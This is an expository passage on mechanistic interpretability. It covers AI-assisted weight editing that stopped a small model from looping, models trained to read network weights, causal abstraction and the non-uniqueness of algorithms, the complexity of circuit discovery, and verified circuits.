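Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the residual stream, which the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write to. It removed that direction from the output weights of 64 hidden units in each of these layers. Each unit writes to 1,024 coordinates, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The share of answers that reached the limit fell to 33%, and the share of correct answers rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

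The model did not learn any mathematics from the edit. When Kundu ran the unedited model, every answer it finished was correct, so its low score came entirely from failing to finish. The MIT group also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, and its score barely changed from 6.8%.

Feedback also mattered. With 10 or 25 forward passes, Astra's edits raised Qwen's score only to 12.3% and 14.1%, respectively. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. The process was more like fixing a bug by repeatedly running tests than finding it by reading the code.

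Kundu repeated the experiment with Opus 5.5, which reached 58.1% with a different edit. It multiplied all the logits by 0.68, made the word "Wait" less likely and made the marker that ends the reasoning more likely. It did not change the direction that Astra had removed.

The first of these changes multiplies the logits by 0.68. This has the same effect as raising the temperature, the number by which the system divides the logits before converting them into probabilities. At Qwen's temperature of 0.6, a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is e^(3/0.6), or about 148, times as likely. Multiplying by 0.68 reduces this to about 30 times, so the model departs from a repeated phrase more often. The change also strengthens a penalty on words that have already appeared. This part of the edit alone raised the score to 20.9%, accounting for a little over a quarter of the total gain. Anyone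 can make a similar change in the settings without editing the weights.

Two different edits therefore corrected the same faulty behaviour. A successful edit shows that the changed weights can influence the behaviour, but not that they caused it or that the model that made the edit understood the algorithm.

### Models trained to interpret weights

The idea of training a model for this purpose is older. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) asks why researchers don't simply learn a function from weights to interpretations. Much of the earlier work predicted simpler properties, such as a network's accuracy or its training settings.

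Reading weights is difficult partly because many sets of weights describe the same network. Reordering the units within a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's outputs, so a network with two hidden layers of 32 units has (32!)², or about 7 × 10⁷⁰, equivalent orderings. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) reports that researchers have designed architectures that take this into account. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider field, which also includes models that generate weights.

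Ahmed describes two more recent systems. Weight Oracles are language models fine-tuned on increasingly difficult tasks to read raw weights, while ordinary code does the operations that involve no weights. They simulate small transformers with up to 99% accuracy on held-out examples. Simulating a network does not by itself explain it, since running the forward pass also produces the network's outputs. Diff Interpretation Tuning trains add-on weights that let a model describe how fine-tuning has changed it.

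Training a language model specifically to read weights should make it rely less on guesses from familiar tasks, but this requires many networks whose correct descriptions are already known. Compiled networks qualify, and Thurnherr and Riesen used them to train their decompiler. Networks written by language models could add variety, and each can come with a description of what every unit does. Goworek and colleagues suggest using such networks to test interpretability methods, but note that their relevance to trained networks is not yet established.

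### How much the models can read

On a sceptical reading, the models recognise familiar tasks from a network's outer layers, write down strategies they have already learned, and otherwise use Python to apply standard methods. Most of the evidence above fits this reading. Goworek and colleagues also found that Astra could often identify which of two language models someone had tampered with, but never what the tampering made the model do.

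Marasini and colleagues tested five language models on 42 tasks, with software that detects whether a model secretly runs the network. Scores range from 0 to 1:

| Task type | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Writing networks from nothing | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Repairing networks | 0.40 | 0.57 (on 9 of 13 tasks) |
| Telling impossible repairs from difficult ones | 0.49 | 0.26 |
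| Compressing networks without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 did no better than chance at judging whether a repair was impossible. This judgement requires knowing whether a network lacks an ability or has it but doesn't show it, which was the difference between Gemma and Qwen. The scores are lower bounds because runs that the software flags count as zero until a person reviews them, and nobody had reviewed any yet.

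The results can be read favourably even if the models have no special insight into weights. Without tools, Astra reconstructed the layout of new games from about 17,000 numbers, and Opus 5.5 found the right attention heads in every run. Goworek and colleagues point out that interpretability methods produce far more material than people can inspect, so a model that only matches a competent researcher would still be useful.

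This more modest claim has good support for small networks, but there is very little support for the stronger claim that a language model can state the algorithm of a trained network from its weights. Goworek and colleagues completed their study in three days, and the models they were testing wrote most of the code. Ahmed used a single model, mostly with one run per condition, and Kundu's results from editing Qwen come from one run for each budget.

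Ahmed proposes giving a model a network's weights and one input and asking for the exact logits, which would directly test whether the model can follow a calculation through the layers. The natural test for algorithms would be to repeat the decompilation on a Breakout network trained with PPO, which has no author's plan to recover.

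## Whether a network has one algorithm, and what finding it costs

A trained network, unlike one that someone wrote, has no author's plan to compare with a decompiled algorithm, so researchers need another way to decide whether the network implements that algorithm. The usual standard is causal abstraction, under which a network implements an algorithm if its activations can be translated into values of the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the network and on the algorithm have matching effects.

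### Causal abstraction on four bits

Suppose a network reads four bits, a, b, c and d. It should return 1 if "a equals b" and "c equals d" are both true or both false, and 0 otherwise. One algorithm, Neighbours, computes L, which is true if a = b, and R, which is true if c = d, and returns 1 if L and R agree.

The network has two layers. Layer 1 holds copies of the four bits. Layer 2 holds u = |a − b| and v = |c − d|, and the output is 1 − |u − v|. The translation counts L as true when u = 0 and R as true when v = 0.

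On the input 1111, both u and v are 0 and the output is 1. On 1011, u is 1. If a researcher copies this u into the run on 1111, the output becomes 1 − |1 − 0| = 0. The algorithm also gives 0 when L is false and R is true. The network and the algorithm agree on all four combinations of u and v.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, take the general definition from Beckers and Halpern (2019). It requires a map from network states to algorithm states. The map must reach every state of the algorithm, and interventions on the network must correspond to interventions on the algorithm under that map. A stricter version also requires each variable in the algorithm to have its own units in the network, shared with no other variable.

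Real networks often spread a variable over many units. Researchers therefore first apply a reversible function φ, the alignment map, to a layer's activations h. They replace some of the resulting coordinates with those from another input and convert back:

h_patched = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h′))

The network then finishes its run from h_patched. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such runs in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

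### Two algorithms that both pass

A second algorithm, Crossed, pairs the bits differently. It computes P, which is true if a = c, and Q, which is true if b = d. It returns 1 if P and Q are both true or both false. Crossed and Neighbours give the same output on all 16 inputs, because both return 1 exactly when the number of ones is even.

Crossed does not fit layer 2, because the inputs 1111 and 1100 both give u = v = 0 but a equals c only in the first. Crossed fits layer 1 if the pair of units holding a and c stands for P and the other pair stands for Q. Copying a and c from 0111 into the run on 1111 gives u = 1, v = 0 and an output of 0, as Crossed predicts when P is false and Q is true. The prediction is also correct for every other pair of inputs, so Crossed passes the test even though the network never compares a with c.

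The definition sets no limit on how much a translation may compute, though one can fairly object that layer 1 holds only the values needed to compute P and that the translation does the comparing.

Researchers can find a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that neither approach leads to a unique answer, since one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

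Circuits are not unique even when the whole network is known. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network with two input bits and six parts. The parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁ again, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂ again, and x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0. (XOR returns 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1.) The network combines all six with XOR, and everything cancels except x₂. Of the 64 possible sets of parts, 16 also return x₂ on every input. The usual remedy is to prefer small circuits, and Hadad and colleagues distinguish four degrees of smallness:

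| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example | Number in this network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some part breaks it | All six parts | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 | 1 |

Part 1 copies x₂ from the input. Parts 2 and 4 recover x₂ by combining x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂. These two circuits share no parts, and the full network uses both. Choosing part 1 because it is smaller gives the simplest sufficient account of the network, but not a complete one.

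### Maps that can align almost anything

Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
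- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

This is roughly because the map can calculate any variable of any algorithm from a layer that still contains the whole input. If each output has activations that lead to it, the map can also convert a patched state into activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The network then does little more than store the input and decode the result.

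Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They prove that a transformer with random starting weights and unlimited numerical precision almost certainly loses no information. Layer 2 of the four-bit network does lose information, so Crossed could not fit there.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so they also tried to learn such maps from data. Their main task was the four-bit task with lists of four numbers in place of bits. With a linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, Neighbours fitted the early layers of a small trained network much better than the third. This difference would normally suggest where the network makes its comparisons. With a flexible map, a reversible neural network, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the difference disappeared. The most flexible map reached more than 80% accuracy even in networks with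 random weights.

The experiments did not reproduce the theorem's result for every algorithm. An algorithm that copies the first list and then computes the answer in one step stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, since the layers still seemed to contain the list.

They then tested the Pythia language models, which have 31 to 410 million weights. In the task, a text introduces two people and one of them gives something to the other. After "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to", the model should predict "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. A flexible map aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, none of which could do the task. A linear map came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained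 410-million-weight model, and the map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's.

These results are strong evidence that high interchange intervention accuracy does not by itself prove that a network implements a given algorithm. Sutter and colleagues suggest allowing only linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise a researcher has to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh the two. They cite the number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found as part of the evidence that some concepts are not stored linearly.

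Linear maps do not fully solve the problem either. Crossed needed no transformation of the four-bit network's units. In the language models, a linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task.

Another safeguard is to test the map on new material. The flexible map's accuracy was low when the names in the test texts did not occur in the training texts. A map that had found the model's own variable for "first or second person" should not depend on the particular names. I think combining simple maps with new inputs is a more convincing test than relying on a single number.

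### Comparing networks instead of explanations

It may be possible to tell whether two networks run the same algorithm without first stating what it is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, starts from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all these networks, so the method samples them:

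1. It takes two networks and makes variants of each by changing components outside the circuit for the task. The variants should still run the same algorithm.
2. It measures how well a linear transformation can convert one network's activations into another's.
3. It checks whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.

If both networks run the same algorithm, each network's own variants should be closer than the other's only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If its own variants are always closer, the score is 0. For example, the score is 0.9 if they are closer in 110 of 200 comparisons, and 0.1 if they are closer in 190.

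Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms in RASP, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, but only 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms.

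On the task with two names, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier manual work, which found different circuits in the two families. If the result is right, researchers could study the Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply what they learn about this task to the one with 2.8 billion.

The method requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so it depends on circuit discovery. It also compares activations linearly, so it could miss nonlinear similarities. The answer also depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. For example, both of the small networks that compute a maximum implement "return the larger number", but only one implements "take y, add any excess of x".

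### Which searches are intractable

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find circuits in MLPs. A network with 100 hidden units has about 17 trillion sets of ten units, so trying every set is feasible only for very small networks. A better method would take a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

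For many kinds of circuit, such a method probably doesn't exist. Finding a circuit of limited size that gives the network's output on one input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is quick to check, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the circuit must match the network on every input, even checking a proposal can be very hard.

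| Task | For given inputs | For all inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the network's output | NP-complete | Harder still |
| Find a circuit and one unit whose removal breaks it | Polynomial time | Unknown |
| Find a few units whose removal changes the network's output | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| Find units that are active on one set of inputs and not on another | Polynomial time | Unknown |

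Restricting the search to shallow networks does not remove the difficulty, and neither does accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest.

A simple search makes the second task in the table easy. It starts with a network that gives the right output with all its units and the wrong one with none. The search puts the units in any order and removes the first half. If the output is still right, it removes half of the rest. If the output is wrong, it puts half of the removed units back. The search always keeps one working set and one smaller set that fails, and it stops when they differ by a single unit. This takes about ten runs for 1,000 units. The result is a quasi-minimal circuit, which may contain many superfluous units.

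Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a popular method that tests components one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. The method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits can look convincing on the tested inputs and still contain unnecessary components or fail on other inputs.

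The hardness results are about the worst case, and show that no efficient method is likely to work for every network, including networks designed to be difficult. Training may produce networks whose structure makes the search easier, for instance because many different circuits would count as solutions. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They also point out that programs for the satisfiability problem, which is also NP-complete, work reasonably well in practice. Researchers could convert some circuit searches into satisfiability problems and use these programs to solve them.

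### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues use verifiers, tools that prove properties of networks, to find circuits that match a network on more than a sample of inputs. They give the network and a candidate circuit the same input and use the verifier to try to prove that their logits never differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in a small region around given inputs. If the proof succeeds, they try to remove another part of the circuit.

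They compared this with a search that checks only sampled inputs. For digits, the parts are hidden units. For the other images, they are filters, each of which detects one pattern anywhere in an image.

| Images | Average size, sampling | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average size, proof | Average time, proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
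| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampling search took less than a second. The sampled circuits often fail close to the inputs used to find them, but few extra parts are needed to prevent this. These findings are more informative than the success of the circuits found by proof, which all hold throughout the region by construction.

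Hadad and colleagues can also require a circuit to keep working when the removed units are set to any values they take for inputs in a region. Under certain conditions, adding parts to a circuit that meets both requirements cannot break it, so removing parts one at a time leads to a subset-minimal circuit. The toy XOR network shows that this is not true in general.

The same conditions allow a search for the smallest circuit. Suppose a circuit fails exactly when unit A is removed or units B and C are both removed. A working circuit must then include A and at least one of B and C. The smallest are A with B and A with C, so even the strictest kind of minimality can leave two answers.

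These guarantees cover small regions around particular images, and current verifiers cannot handle the largest models. A proven circuit is a list of filters, which still has to be interpreted before the algorithm can be stated.

### How much explanation to aim for

Some researchers doubt that a large model has a short complete description. A model that can recite a million unrelated facts cannot have a complete description shorter than those facts. For a similar reason, Huang and colleagues expect no simple RASP program to describe a whole language model. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare a theory that describes everything to a map as large as the world. They look instead for laws about aggregates, such as how performance improves with scale, as physicists describe a gas without following every molecule.

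A long description can still be readable in parts, just as anyone can look up one word in a long dictionary. A language model might likewise have a short procedure for retrieving facts and a long list of facts, though nobody has shown that a large model divides so neatly. Laws about aggregates do not describe a network's algorithm. The two small networks that compute a maximum, for example, perform equally well on every input, so no law about performance can distinguish them. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to support mechanistic interpretability, as physics supports biology, and do not propose it as a substitute.

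Others prefer partial explanations that serve a purpose. Adolfi and colleagues want short explanations that help people predict or control a network, even in a limited sense. Partial explanations are enough for much useful work. For example, the edits that stopped Qwen3.5-0.8B from repeating itself raised its score without anyone stating the algorithm it uses for mathematics.

Researchers can't easily tell where a partial explanation stops being reliable. Most of Hadad and colleagues' sampled circuits failed near the inputs used to find them. Testing more inputs helps with common failures but not with extremely rare ones, such as ARC's example of a catastrophe that needs three unlikely conditions at once. The best argument for a full explanation is that it would let a researcher calculate the probability of such an event.

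Critics can reply that ARC has not managed this for a network with 432 weights. ARC's answer is to start with small networks. It doesn't expect full explanations to be short, so its position is compatible with the view that large models have no short description.

ARC's standard also avoids part of the uniqueness problem. The standard for an explanation is the accuracy of the estimates it yields, and Neighbours and Crossed yield the same estimate of how often the four-bit network returns 1. But someone who wants to know what happens when u changes still has to choose between them.
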